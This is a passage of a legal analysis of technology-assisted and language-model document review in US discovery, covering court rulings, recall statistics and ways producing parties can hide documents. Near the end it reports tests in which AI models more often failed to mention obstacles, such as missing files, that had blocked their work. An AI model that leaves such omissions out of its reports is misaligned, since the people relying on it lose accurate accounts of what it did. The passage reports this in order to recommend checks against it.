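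Peck gave five reasons for approving predictive coding: the parties' agreement, the number of documents, the method's superiority to keywords and manual review, its cost, and MSL's openness about the process. He based the claim of superiority on Roitblat's merger study and Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article, and he called the belief that manual review is the "gold standard" a myth. Those studies are stronger evidence for his view on cost and precision than on recall.

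In April 2012 District Judge Andrew Carter upheld Peck's rulings on narrower grounds. A district judge overturns a magistrate judge's discovery order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Carter didn't have to rule on the merits of TAR in general. He found the complaints about reliability premature, because the protocol let the plaintiffs take part and check the results, and the court could still change the method if it failed.

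### The producing party chooses the method

Three years later, in a dispute between the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale, Peck wrote that it was "now black letter law" that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) still quotes the phrase as evidence that courts accept the technology. But Rio Tinto and Vale had already agreed to use TAR, so Peck was summarizing other rulings rather than overruling an objection.

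In March 2015, in Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn, the Irish High Court allowed the bank to use predictive coding on about 680,000 documents despite objections from members of the Quinn family. The judge found nothing in the Irish rules that required people to read every document, and accepted evidence that the software was at least as accurate as manual review. In February 2016 an English court approved predictive coding for about three million documents in Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property, where the parties had agreed to use it. The court's reasons included the cost of manual review, the tens of millions of pounds at stake, and the lack of evidence that software would find fewer of the relevant documents. A few months later, in Brown v. BCA Trading, another English court approved it over an objection.

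In Hyles v. New York City (2016), Peck considered whether a receiving party can force its opponent to use TAR. Hyles, who was suing the city for discrimination, wanted it to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords. Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR would be cheaper and better, but refused to order it. He relied on a principle published by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that the producing party is best placed to choose how to search its own files. He added that refusing to use TAR might one day be unreasonable, but was not yet.

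A receiving party therefore can neither veto TAR nor insist on it, and has to show that the search its opponent chose was inadequate. In re Biomet, a 2013 case about hip implants, shows how difficult that is. Biomet had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before applying TAR, and the plaintiffs wanted it to start again with TAR on the whole collection. Sampling suggested that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the excluded documents were responsive, or between 86,000 and 207,000 documents. The judge refused to order a new search because it would have cost too much for what it was likely to add.

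Livingston v. City of Chicago (2020) had a similar outcome. Search terms had reduced about 1.5 million emails to fewer than 200,000, and the city wanted to use CAL on those. The plaintiffs asked the court to make the city either use TAR on the full collection or let them help train the software. The judge left the choice to the city, which had disclosed its software and its plan for testing the discard pile.

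### Samples, statistics and lawyers' confidential work

Lawyers call a receiving party's request to know how its opponent searched "discovery on discovery". Judges generally dislike these requests because they concern the conduct of the lawsuit rather than the events in dispute. Producing parties also invoke the work-product doctrine, which protects what lawyers prepare for a case, especially their thinking. They argue that the labels a lawyer gives documents reveal how the lawyer sees the case.

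Peck acknowledged in Rio Tinto that courts were split over how much a party must reveal about its training documents. He didn't have to settle the question because the parties had agreed to share theirs. He observed that CAL makes the seed set less important and that a receiving party can check the results in other ways, such as asking for an estimate of recall, looking for gaps in the production or examining a sample of the rejected documents.

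In Winfield v. City of New York (2017), residents challenging the city's housing policy had found documents that the city's reviewers had wrongly marked as non-responsive. Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker privately reviewed the city's description of its TAR process and found it adequate. She still ordered the city to give the plaintiffs a sample of 300 non-privileged documents, because the examples they had found justified a closer look.

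In re Valsartan (2020) concerned contaminated blood-pressure drugs. The drug maker Teva had agreed on search terms with the plaintiffs and then wanted to use continuous active learning (CAL) to avoid reading all the results. The judge refused to let Teva do this on its own terms because it had disclosed the plan too late under the discovery protocol.

Companies under merger investigation have to reveal much more. The Federal Trade Commission's model second request requires a company that uses TAR to describe how it trained and tested the software, and to hand over its statistical analyses of recall and precision. This much disclosure is therefore practical, at least in large matters. But a merging company has good reason to cooperate because it needs the agency's clearance, while most defendants in a lawsuit gain nothing by cooperating.

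Some recent rulings have favoured testing. In March 2025, a California court held in Andersen v. Stability AI, a copyright case brought by artists, that the discovery protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures", as EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* reports. In June 2025, another order from the same district concerned passengers suing Uber over sexual assaults, who had to produce social media posts. The court let Uber audit samples of the passengers' lawyers' decisions about what was responsive, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

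Uber faced a similar demand itself a year later, in a lawsuit brought by the Federal Trade Commission. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) describes the dispute. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents from its custodians' files and said it was a quarter of the way through. The agency considered the implied total of 72,000 "shockingly low". Uber replied that the estimate left out Slack chat messages and that the total would be closer to 156,000. Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of documents responsive. Uber attributed this to broad search terms, but the agency suspected the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly.

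On July 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to produce 300 random non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the seed set. He saw "no real way" to resolve the dispute without data. He also rejected Uber's work-product argument. If a label of "non-responsive" revealed a lawyer's thinking, he reasoned, so would a label of "responsive", and no party would ever have to produce anything. But he refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because its production was due in 11 days.

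A sample of 300 is informative when responsive documents are this common. Of every 1,000 documents, Uber's reviewers marked about 100 responsive and 900 not. If 5% of the 900 were responsive, the reviewers missed 45 of the 145 responsive documents, or about three in ten, and the sample would contain about 15 such mistakes. If only 1% of all the documents had been responsive, a team that missed the same share would leave about one mistake in the sample. The ordered sample tests only the labels that people gave at the start, not how many documents the trained software later missed.

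### Schulte v. LinkedIn

A language model has no seed set to sample. The first federal ruling on a language model that makes the final decisions came from the same court as the Uber order, two days earlier. In that case, Schulte v. LinkedIn, subscribers to LinkedIn Premium accuse the company of monopolizing professional social networking. An existing order required each side to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents.

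According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs its 25 search strings on May 15, 2026, and disclosed that it would use aiR, Relativity's language-model tool, on the documents they matched. The plaintiffs asked for more information on May 23. LinkedIn then explained that it had no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category of the model's labels. The search strings left 204,444 documents for the model to label.

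The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to prohibit the culling, to make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of its 19 custodians, and to make it disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the model's output. She refused all three requests on June 30.

On culling, Beeler applied Biomet and Livingston and treated the language model as a form of TAR. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that any of LinkedIn's 25 search strings was too narrow. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasoning on cost. Two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes of files, so running aiR on everything would have meant processing, storing and checking several terabytes. She ordered the parties to discuss the strings and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if they couldn't agree.

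Beeler gave two reasons for withholding the figures. LinkedIn had already disclosed more than the existing order required, and the plaintiffs had identified no "specific deficiency" in its production. They had pointed only to the number of documents left for review, which she thought proved nothing.

DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), co-written by the now-retired judge Andrew Peck, calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. The ruling is weak authority for that point because the plaintiffs never challenged the practice and Beeler didn't have to consider whether it was sound. A British tribunal was more guarded in Gormsen v. Meta in December 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, it neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review, said it could supplement human review under rigorous checks, and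 doubted that language models could handle a case of that complexity.

### Should the receiving party have to show a deficiency first?

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls Schulte "a resounding win for the defense" and defends the decision mainly on cost. Language models make reading cheaper, but a company still pays to collect and store the files. The firm argues that companies adopt AI to spend less on discovery, not to widen it, and would have little reason to adopt better tools if every saving led to a larger search.

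Confidentiality also supports Beeler's ruling. Berman and colleagues compare the instructions for a language model to the written guidelines that lawyers give human reviewers, which are normally protected as work product, but they note that it is still an open question whether courts will protect the instructions in the same way. The principle that Peck applied in Hyles supports the ruling too, since LinkedIn knows its own files and vocabulary better than the plaintiffs do. A party whose lawyers read everything by hand seldom has to report their error rate, so requiring an error rate only from parties that use software would discourage a method that may be no worse.

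These arguments are stronger against some of the plaintiffs' demands than others. Cost is a good reason not to run aiR on several terabytes, but a poor reason to withhold an estimate from samples that LinkedIn was checking anyway. Instructions to a model may show how a lawyer sees the case, but an elusion rate shows very little of that. A company that knows its files is equipped to choose a method, but that knowledge doesn't make it neutral when it judges the results.

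The main objection is that the only evidence of a deficiency may be in the figures that the producing party withholds. ComplexDiscovery observes that only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. If a party produces 8,000 responsive documents, the receiving party sees the same 8,000 whether the discard pile contains another 2,000 responsive ones (80% recall) or another 20,000 (29% recall). The receiving party may notice a missing custodian or a conversation that breaks off, but a review that misses a whole subject may leave no such trace.

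Faced with this kind of uncertainty, Hixson ordered disclosure because the parties couldn't resolve their disagreement without data, while Beeler refused it because the plaintiffs had no data to support their suspicion. The cases differ because the Federal Trade Commission had a specific complaint about how reviewers were labelling documents, while the LinkedIn plaintiffs had only a total. LinkedIn also had an order that defined what it must disclose. Even so, Hixson's approach fits the problem better. Disclosing a small sample of what the model rejected, or the validation results with their sample sizes, would take LinkedIn little effort and give the plaintiffs evidence to argue from. It would also cause some disputes, because small samples give imprecise estimates that each side can interpret in its own favour.

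### What parties can agree in advance

WilmerHale advises parties that want such figures to write the disclosure into the discovery protocol at the start, and some now do. In a price-fixing lawsuit against the healthcare company Zelis and several large insurers, the two sides asked a Massachusetts court in July 2026 to approve the TAR protocol attached to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). Under the proposed protocol, a party using CAL may not stop until the last three or four batches, totaling at least 1,000 documents, contain no more than 10% to 15% responsive documents. The party must then show a recall of at least 70%.

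The test follows Grossman and Cormack's blind procedure, with samples of 400 documents that the review selected, 400 that people rejected and 1,200 that nobody read. The producing party discloses the recall estimate, each number used to calculate it, and the responsive documents that the review missed. Under the protocol, reaching 70% recall is strong but not conclusive evidence of a good review, so both sides then consider whether the missed documents are new or important.

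Whether a review meets that pass mark can depend on a single document. In the earlier example, the review found 8,000 responsive documents, people wrongly rejected 1,500 and nobody read 980,000. Each responsive document in the sample of 1,200 represents about 817 in the unread pile. If the sample contains two, estimated recall is 72% and the review passes, but if it contains three, estimated recall is 67% and the review fails. The calculation also leaves out any documents that search terms removed.

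On July 7, 2026, the court in James v. Cerebras Systems, a California case, entered a protocol with separate rules for language models. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties must log revisions to their instructions to the model and sample the discard pile at 95% confidence. Twigger, in *Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger*, adds that they must report recall and precision, and that the protocol has controls for combining several methods. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the case with Schulte, where the plaintiffs had no such agreement to enforce.

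| | Schulte | Zelis | Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Judge treated them as TAR | Outside the definition of TAR | Separate rules |
| What a party must disclose | That it intends to use TAR | Recall estimate, the figures behind it and missed documents found in the samples | Instructions to the model and validation figures |
| Minimum result | None | 70% recall | Elusion of 3% or less |

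The Cerebras limit on elusion offers little protection. A review that found 8,000 responsive documents and left the earlier discard pile of 990,000 could meet the limit with a recall of 21%. The recall report is therefore the more useful safeguard.

The Zelis protocol defines TAR as software that learns from the labels human reviewers give, which doesn't describe a language model working from written instructions. A party that used one could argue that the 70% minimum and the blind sample didn't apply. This problem didn't arise in Schulte, because Beeler treated aiR as TAR. New protocols should define TAR as software that selects or excludes documents, regardless of how it learns.

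### Rulings on prompts and AI agents

Courts have also started to restrict the receiving party's tools. In *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, Robinson (2026) reports a December 2, 2026 ruling that a defendant broke a confidentiality order by giving an AI agent access to Airbnb's files without first certifying the required safeguards.

Another recent ruling weakens the assumption that instructions to a model always stay confidential. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a district judge held that the prompts an expert witness's team had used to choose documents for her to review were part of the basis for her opinions, which Rule 26 requires an expert to disclose. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. This disclosure duty applies to expert witnesses, not to parties answering document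 requests, so the ruling doesn't entitle a receiving party to its opponent's prompts. But a producing party that later has to defend its review will need a complete record of its own prompts, which it can't reliably recreate after dozens of revisions.

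## How the producing side's choices can hide documents

Courts usually let the producing party choose how it searches and seldom make it disclose its figures. The people best placed to catch a slanted or careless review are therefore those who can open the producer's files: the lawyer who signs the response, an in-house auditor, or a court-appointed neutral expert.

In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) examined each stage of a TAR review for decisions that can steer it away from damaging documents. They write that intent is nearly impossible to discern in any of these decisions, because carelessness can produce the same results. A checker should therefore start with what the review missed and consider motives later. Altering the documents themselves can also mislead the software, but that is evidence tampering, which courts already punish.

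### Files that nobody collects

One of the best-documented cases of hidden documents did not involve TAR. In 2005 the chip maker Qualcomm sued its competitor Broadcom for infringing two patents. Broadcom replied that Qualcomm had lost the right to enforce them by taking part in the Joint Video Team (JVT), which wrote a technical standard for video in 2002 and early 2003. Participants had to disclose relevant patents and license them free or on reasonable terms. Qualcomm said it had joined only after the standard was finished.

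The US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008) describes how that story was exposed as false. Qualcomm put forward two employees in turn as its most knowledgeable witnesses on the JVT. The first testified falsely that Qualcomm had never been involved, and the second testified falsely that it had joined only in late 2003. Nobody had searched either witness's computer. In January 2007, during the trial, a lawyer preparing another employee to testify searched her laptop for the name of a JVT mailing list and found 21 emails from 2002. The trial team decided the emails were not responsive and withheld them. Four days later, one of Qualcomm's lawyers told the judge there was no evidence that anyone had sent an email to that list. The emails came out because Broadcom's lawyer asked the employee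 on cross-examination whether she had received any.

Broadcom won, and after the trial Qualcomm searched the email archives of 21 employees and found more than 46,000 documents that it should have produced. It had handed over 1.2 million pages of marginally relevant material. In January 2008 Magistrate Judge Barbara Major concluded that Qualcomm had withheld the documents on purpose. She ordered the company to pay about $8.5 million and sanctioned six of its outside lawyers.

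The trial judge set aside the sanctions on the lawyers two months later, so that they could defend themselves using their confidential exchanges with Qualcomm. After hearing the new evidence, Major decided not to sanction them. The US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys* (2010) gives the reasons. One lawyer had asked for the witnesses' own files, but Qualcomm's paralegals told him that these would probably duplicate company databases already in the search. He accepted this without checking. By the defence's count, 15 employees had assured the lawyers on 31 occasions that Qualcomm had certainly or probably not taken part. The decision was based on how the lawyers had searched and what Qualcomm had told them, although Guha and colleagues write that the court reversed the sanctions for "unrelated reasons".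 Qualcomm never appealed its own penalty.

The failure to search the laptops was part of a deliberate concealment by the company and, as far as the court could tell, an honest mistake by its lawyers. A checker could have caught the problem without knowing whether it was intentional. Software can test the claim that a witness's files are duplicates by hashing every file on one laptop and looking for the same hashes in the collection. The checker should also compare the list of searched custodians with the people who will testify and the people who attended the events in dispute. Major noted that nobody had looked at travel records to see which employees went to the places where the JVT met.

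Search terms can lose documents in the same way. Terms copied from the request will miss a project's internal nickname, and employees may avoid the obvious words. Guha and colleagues cite a newspaper report that Google trained its staff not to use terms such as "market" and "network effects", which matter in competition cases. Narrow terms leave the same gap whether a party chose them on purpose or didn't know its engineers' jargon. A sample of the culled documents will reveal a large loss, such as the one in the earlier example, where the reported recall was 80% and the true recall was 60%. The checker can also take responsive documents that someone found without the terms, perhaps on a witness's laptop, and count how many contain at least one of the terms.

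### What an average can hide

Suppose Qualcomm's 21 emails had been in the running example's collection of a million documents, where 10,000 are responsive and the review finds 8,000. If the 8,000 include the 21 emails, recall is 80%. If the review misses all 21 but finds the other 7,979, recall is 79.8%. Missing the evidence that decides the case lowers recall by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the margin of error of any affordable sample. A sample of the discard pile would probably not contain the emails either. If 21 of the 990,000 documents there are the emails, a random sample of 1,500 has about a 3% chance of including even one, and a sample of 15,000 has a 27% chance.

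Producing parties consider this worry exaggerated. EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019), written from their perspective, uses an analysis by Herbert Roitblat to argue that a well-trained TAR review with 80% recall is very unlikely to miss an important fact. It adds that experienced practitioners rarely, if ever, find anything significant among the documents the software rejected.

That argument is fair if the misses are random. If three emails report the same fact and the review has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it will miss all three less than 1% of the time. But Qualcomm's 21 emails came from two related mailing lists, discussed the same standard and were stored on the same laptop. A review that misses one of them will probably miss the others for the same reason. The practitioners' experience is also weak evidence, because few of them search the rejected documents hard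 enough to find such a small group.

Larger groups can disappear into an average too. Guha and colleagues give an invented example in which the software handles technical reports well but struggles with short, misspelled emails:

| Type of document | Responsive | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reports | 800 | 700 | 87.5% |
| Emails | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Together | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

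A party that reports only the last line meets a 75% target. It may be hiding the result for emails or may never have calculated it.

Epic Games and other plaintiffs raised a similar complaint against Apple in 2020. According to their letter to the court, which Guha and colleagues describe, 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents that Apple produced were versions of one automatically generated email. If those counted, Apple could exceed 75% recall overall while finding only 57% of the other responsive documents. The parties had already agreed to leave such large groups out of the calculation, but they still disputed the issue. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because two versions of an email that differ by a single character have different hashes.

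The remedy is to calculate recall separately for each request, document type and important custodian. Software can also sort the collection into clusters of similar documents, which helps when nobody knows in advance where recall is low. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that the samples may be impractically large when responsive documents are rare. Measuring recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 responsive documents for each group.

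Detecting disastrously low recall takes far fewer documents. Suppose the checker draws random emails from the whole collection until the sample contains 20 responsive ones, which means labelling about 2,000 emails if 1% are responsive. If the review's true recall on emails is 75%, the chance that it found 10 or fewer of the 20 is only about 1%. If its true recall is 25%, that chance is more than 99%.

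To find a group as small as 21 emails, the checker has to search the discard pile instead of sampling it, looking for the names, dates, mailing lists and meetings on which the case depends. A single search for a mailing list's name found the emails on the Qualcomm laptop.

### Teaching the software what counts

Guha and colleagues imagine that Qualcomm had trained a classifier. The two sides agree on some good responsive examples. For the non-responsive ones, somebody picks ordinary emails, many from other mailing lists. The classifier learns to treat mailing-list emails as irrelevant and ranks the JVT emails near the bottom. Every label in the seed set is correct, so a lawyer who inspected it might see nothing wrong.

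Peck observed in Rio Tinto that continuous active learning (CAL) should be less sensitive to its first examples, but the evidence is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite experiments by Christian Mahoney and others in which the choice of starting documents markedly affected CAL. In Cormack and Grossman's 2014 simulations, one CAL review had to go through most of the collection because of a poor start.

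Someone checking the training can count the labelled examples in each cluster. A large cluster with no examples, or only non-responsive ones, needs its own sample. Mahoney's group got better results when it spread the seed set evenly across clusters. The checker can also retrain the classifier on different examples and read the documents that rise furthest in the ranking.

A language model works from instructions instead of a seed set, and these can narrow the search just as effectively. Qualcomm argued that only submitting a technical proposal to the JVT created a duty to disclose patents. Broadcom had asked for more, including documents about attendance and any other involvement. Instructions that defined "participation" as submitting a proposal would lead a model to reject most of what Broadcom wanted. A lawyer who had heard only the client's account might write them in good faith. To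 test for this, someone who has read the request but not the producer's instructions should write a second set. The checker then runs the model with each set on the same sample and reads the documents that get different labels.

Borderline documents give the producing party more opportunity to leave documents out, because its lawyers also label the sample that measures their work. Suppose a fair reading of the request covers 10,000 documents, but the lawyers use a narrow reading that covers 6,000. Their review finds 5,400 of those and nothing else. They report a recall of 90%, but under the fair reading it is 54%. A larger sample won't reveal this if the same lawyers label it.

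A neutral labeller will reveal documents that the producer left out by reading the request narrowly, if the labeller works from the request itself and doesn't know how the producer labelled each document. The parties may still disagree about the fair reading, but they will have specific documents to argue about.

Overly generous labels can also hide important documents. If reviewers mark every routine technical specification as responsive, the software will keep finding more of them, and recall will look high even though the few revealing emails remain unfound. Cautious reviewers may also label too generously because they don't want to miss anything. The neutral labeller should therefore mark which documents are important, so that the checker can calculate recall for those alone.

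### One model for several requests

A lawsuit may involve dozens of requests, and training a separate classifier for each costs more than training one for all of them. The producing party often has a good reason to combine requests, but the classifier can then miss the documents for a small request. In another of Guha and colleagues' examples, one request covers 100,000 documents about patent filings and another covers 21 about the JVT. Those 21 are 0.02% of the responsive documents, so a classifier can miss all of them and still score well.

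Researchers have found the same weakness in software that reads medical images. Some systems for interpreting chest X-rays had learned to treat a chest drain as a sign of the disease, so they did badly on patients without one, and this failure was not visible in the average score.

It isn't clear how often this happens in legal review. In 2015, Cormack and Grossman simulated CAL on topics with several parts and found that it reached high recall on each part. Guha and colleagues cite that result as evidence against their own argument, but want tests on more collections, algorithms and request sizes before they dismiss the risk.

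Calculating recall separately for each request will show whether one was neglected, if that request covers enough documents to sample. For a very small request, the checker can run CAL on that request alone, starting from a single responsive document. Reading the top of the new ranking for a few hours may show whether the combined model missed documents.

### Stopping before a subject turns up

A review that aims for 75% recall may miss a quarter of the responsive documents, and the stopping point affects which ones. If the training has caused documents on one subject to be ranked low, an early stop will leave most of them unread. The producing party can defend that stop as proportionate, and often it will be proportionate.

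Guha and colleagues ran a small simulation of this problem. They hid two JVT documents, an email chain and a set of meeting notes, among 1,329 irrelevant messages about related technical subjects. They gave the email chain to a classifier as its first example, then labelled one document at a time in the order the software selected them. The classifier rated the meeting notes irrelevant with high confidence until about round 400, when the software selected them for labelling. Anyone who stopped at round 300 would have missed the only other relevant document, although nobody had tried to rig the labels.

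The result illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it. There was only one document to find, and the researchers warn that their very simple model may not represent other software. Someone reading the messages in random order would have reached the notes by round 400 about 30% of the time. The simulation also trained the classifier first and then applied it to the remaining messages, so it doesn't show how CAL would perform.

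In a real review, the checker can look up when each kind of responsive document first appeared. If a new subject or a new custodian was still turning up in the last few batches, the lawyers probably stopped too soon. A random sample from each cluster of unread documents tests more directly whether they did. The party should also write down its stopping rule before the review begins, so the checker can see whether the lawyers followed it.

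### When the reported precision was wrong

Wrong figures can also conceal a production that contains too much. In a class action over domestic air fares, passengers accused the largest US airlines of conspiring to restrain trade. United agreed to reach a recall of at least 75%, and to aim higher if it could do so with "a reasonable level of precision". According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018), United sent its figures one business day before the production was due. They included results from its control set (a labelled sample for measuring the software during training) and the raw counts from a separate validation sample. The plaintiffs calculated recall and precision from those counts.

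| | Control set, as United reported it | Validation sample |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 97.4% |
| Precision | 58% | 16.7% |
| Responsive documents implied in a production of 3.5 million | about 2 million | about 600,000 |

From May until late July, the two sides exchanged messages about the difference. United then said it had misreported the control-set figures and that the correct ones matched the validation sample. By then the plaintiffs had 70 lawyers reading documents from several airlines. At 25 documents an hour, they would have needed about 2,000 hours each, or a year of full-time work, to read United's 3.5 million.

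The plaintiffs accused United of dumping documents on them. United replied that the plaintiffs had asked for high recall and "got what they bargained for". The judge didn't decide whether United had dumped documents, and gave the plaintiffs six more months.

United's software had a recall of 97.4%, which means that it missed only about 16,000 responsive documents. These figures don't support Guha and colleagues' use of the case to illustrate how a flood of marginal documents can make software miss the important ones. The plaintiffs lost time. They discovered the error because their agreement entitled them to the number of true positives, false positives and false negatives, not just percentages. A checker should start from the counts and recalculate every reported figure, and should also ask whether the recall figure includes privileged documents, which the software may have found but the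 other side will never receive.

### Choosing the software

The choice of software can favour the producing party even if every later step is fair. Many programs ignore rare words to save computing time. A classifier that keeps only the 20,000 most common words in the collection may drop "JVT" and so process an email inviting someone to join the JVT list without the list's name. Poor optical character recognition can garble the same three letters in a scanned document. Both are ordinary technical shortcomings, and Guha and colleagues concede that a judge would have trouble telling a reasonable design decision from a cynical one.

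Companies that are often in court have an additional advantage, because each lawsuit leaves them with labelled documents on which they can compare programs. If one program does well on long reports and badly on chat messages, a company with damaging chats could choose it, and the other side would have no data to show the weakness. Public test collections don't help much, because they are small and contain few of the newer kinds of document, such as chats.

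The checker has the data to compare the chosen program with an alternative. Running both on the same labelled sample, and scoring chats, emails, scans and long reports separately, will show whether either tends to miss one type of document. The checker should also make sure the software can read the names the case depends on. If the company used different settings in earlier lawsuits, it should be able to explain why it changed them.

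### Does TAR make abuse more likely?

Several legal scholars fear that technology-assisted review can help the producing side hide documents. As Guha and colleagues report, Dana Remus warned in 2014 that lawyers who train the software can continue the aggressive tactics they used before. Seth Endo argued that opaque software makes it harder for the other side to participate and encourages gamesmanship. David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach fear that automated review could lead to more abuse than human review and be harder to supervise. They expect that tricks buried in code will go unnoticed, especially when the opponent can't afford its own experts.

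Guha and colleagues accept that one bad decision can spread through millions of documents, that impressive statistics can wrongly reassure a judge, and that fewer people see what is going on. They nevertheless conclude that abuse is possible but preventable, for three reasons. Existing sanctions deter the most blatant forms. Attempts to steer the software often succeed only in part, so some of the damaging documents still come out. And opponents can negotiate for better metrics, random seed sets and audits. Where one of these protections is missing, they consider abuse highly dangerous and perhaps even likely. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano say in a later book chapter, *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, that their remedies are "not bulletproof".

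The second reason is the weakest. Guha and colleagues cite Qualcomm as a case in which the opponent, Broadcom, uncovered the abuse through depositions and searches. But the witnesses in those depositions gave false testimony, and Broadcom learned of the 21 emails only near the end of the trial. Almost its only lead was an old mailing list that included one Qualcomm address. If Broadcom's lawyer had not asked one particular question, the emails might have stayed hidden.

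Neither side of this debate has much evidence about how often people manipulate TAR. The list of weaknesses is based mainly on research into other uses of machine learning, invented examples and one tiny simulation. The shortage of proven cases isn't very reassuring, since Guha and colleagues point out that sanctions may be rare because nobody can reliably measure whether parties comply.

Whether TAR is easier to check than manual review depends on who is checking. An outsider, such as the opposing party, can question human reviewers under oath but may not know what a classifier has learned. The producing party can check software more easily, because it can rerun the review with different examples, score every document and see exactly what was rejected. It couldn't do the same with a review by 200 contract lawyers who have since left. TAR therefore makes it easier for an honest producing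 party to catch its own mistakes, but it also gives a dishonest one new ways to hide documents from an opponent who can't run those tests.

That difference also bears on whether the producing party should disclose its seed set. Grossman and Cormack (2014), in *Comments on "The Implications of Rule 26(g)"*, call such disclosure "false comfort" for the receiving party (quoted by Guha and colleagues). They are right that it reveals little about completeness, since a classifier can learn the wrong pattern even when every label is correct, as in the mailing-list example. Seed documents can still reveal that reviewers are reading a request too narrowly, as the Federal Trade Commission suspected in Uber's case. For detecting other problems, testing the documents that the finished review rejected is more informative.

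### What sanctions can reach

Courts can punish deliberate concealment severely. Guha and colleagues mention cases where parties deleted thousands of emails or altered a photograph. Professional rules forbid lawyers from hiding evidence, and more than 38 states expect them to understand the technology they use.

Carelessness is harder to punish. The Qualcomm lawyer who signed the responses escaped sanctions under Rule 26(g) because Major found that his inquiry, although flawed, had been reasonable and that employees had misled him. She could sanction the other lawyers under the court's inherent power to punish misconduct only if they had acted in bad faith, and she found that they had not.

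In her 2008 order, Major pointed out an odd gap in Rule 37. If a party refuses to produce documents and its opponent wins a motion to compel, the court can make the party, its lawyers or both pay. Qualcomm had falsely promised to produce the JVT documents, so Broadcom had no reason to file such a motion. Without one, Broadcom could seek Rule 37 sanctions against Qualcomm but not against its lawyers, who were therefore better protected than if Qualcomm had openly refused.

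Most of a party's choices in technology-assisted review (TAR) are hard to penalize. A party may combine requests, stop early, report one overall recall figure or use software with a small vocabulary, and defend each decision as a sensible way to save money. Guha and colleagues call much of this gamesmanship that the rules don't punish, because a party only has to provide reasonable metrics, not the best available ones.

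A detailed protocol can change that once a judge makes it an order. If the protocol requires the party to report recall for each request, sample the culled documents and keep to a stated stopping rule, failing to do so breaches the order. The other side then doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hide anything, since courts can impose Rule 37 sanctions for negligence.

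## How the receiving side can test a production

Unless a court order or an agreement allows it, the receiving party can't sample the discard pile or rerun the producing party's software. It can use the documents it received, its own files, witness testimony and whatever outsiders have kept. These can help it find the important documents in a large production and sometimes show that others are missing, but they can't prove that a production is complete. Computer scientists have designed a procedure that would provide such proof if a neutral third party held all the files, but it depends on conditions that lawsuits seldom meet.

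### Finding the important documents

The receiving party can use the same software as its opponent but needs to train it differently. Every document in the production should already be responsive, so the recipient's lawyers label documents as important or unimportant to their case. With continuous active learning (CAL), they can start from one damaging email, or from an invented one that describes what they hope to find, and read whatever the software ranks highest. They have no duty to find everything, so they can stop once they have the evidence they need.

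Besides ranking documents, a language model can summarize them, pick out key people and organizations, build timelines from the evidence and draft questions for witnesses. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell of the US District Court for the District of Kansas lists these among its uses in her March 2026 order in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*.

Using a classifier and a language model together saves money on a very large production, such as the 3.5 million documents that United delivered in the air-fares case. At 11 to 50 cents per document, running the language model on all of them would cost between $385,000 and $1.75 million. If the classifier ranked the documents first and the model labelled only the top 100,000, the model would cost between $11,000 and $50,000. The recipient would then depend on the classifier to rank the important documents highly, and an affordable sample of the other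 3.4 million would show a problem only if the classifier had ranked many important documents too low. Any the recipient overlooked would be in addition to those the producing party had missed.

### Mistakes by the machine reader

If a recipient gives an AI agent 5,000 documents, the agent may summarize only 4,900 and not mention the rest. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The tests didn't involve legal review, but productions often contain files that won't open. The recipient should number the files beforehand, require a line of output for each, and use ordinary software to compare the output with the file list. This is a much stronger check than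 asking the model whether it read everything.

Language models can be inconsistent from one run to the next even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 easy questions, each in four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as solved only if the model got all 16 answers right, four for each version.

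If the mistakes had been random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have got all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher, which means the mistakes bunch together on certain questions. A recipient that runs the same model over a production twice will therefore catch some of the model's mistakes but repeat many others. Having a lawyer read a sample of the documents the model dismissed is a better check.

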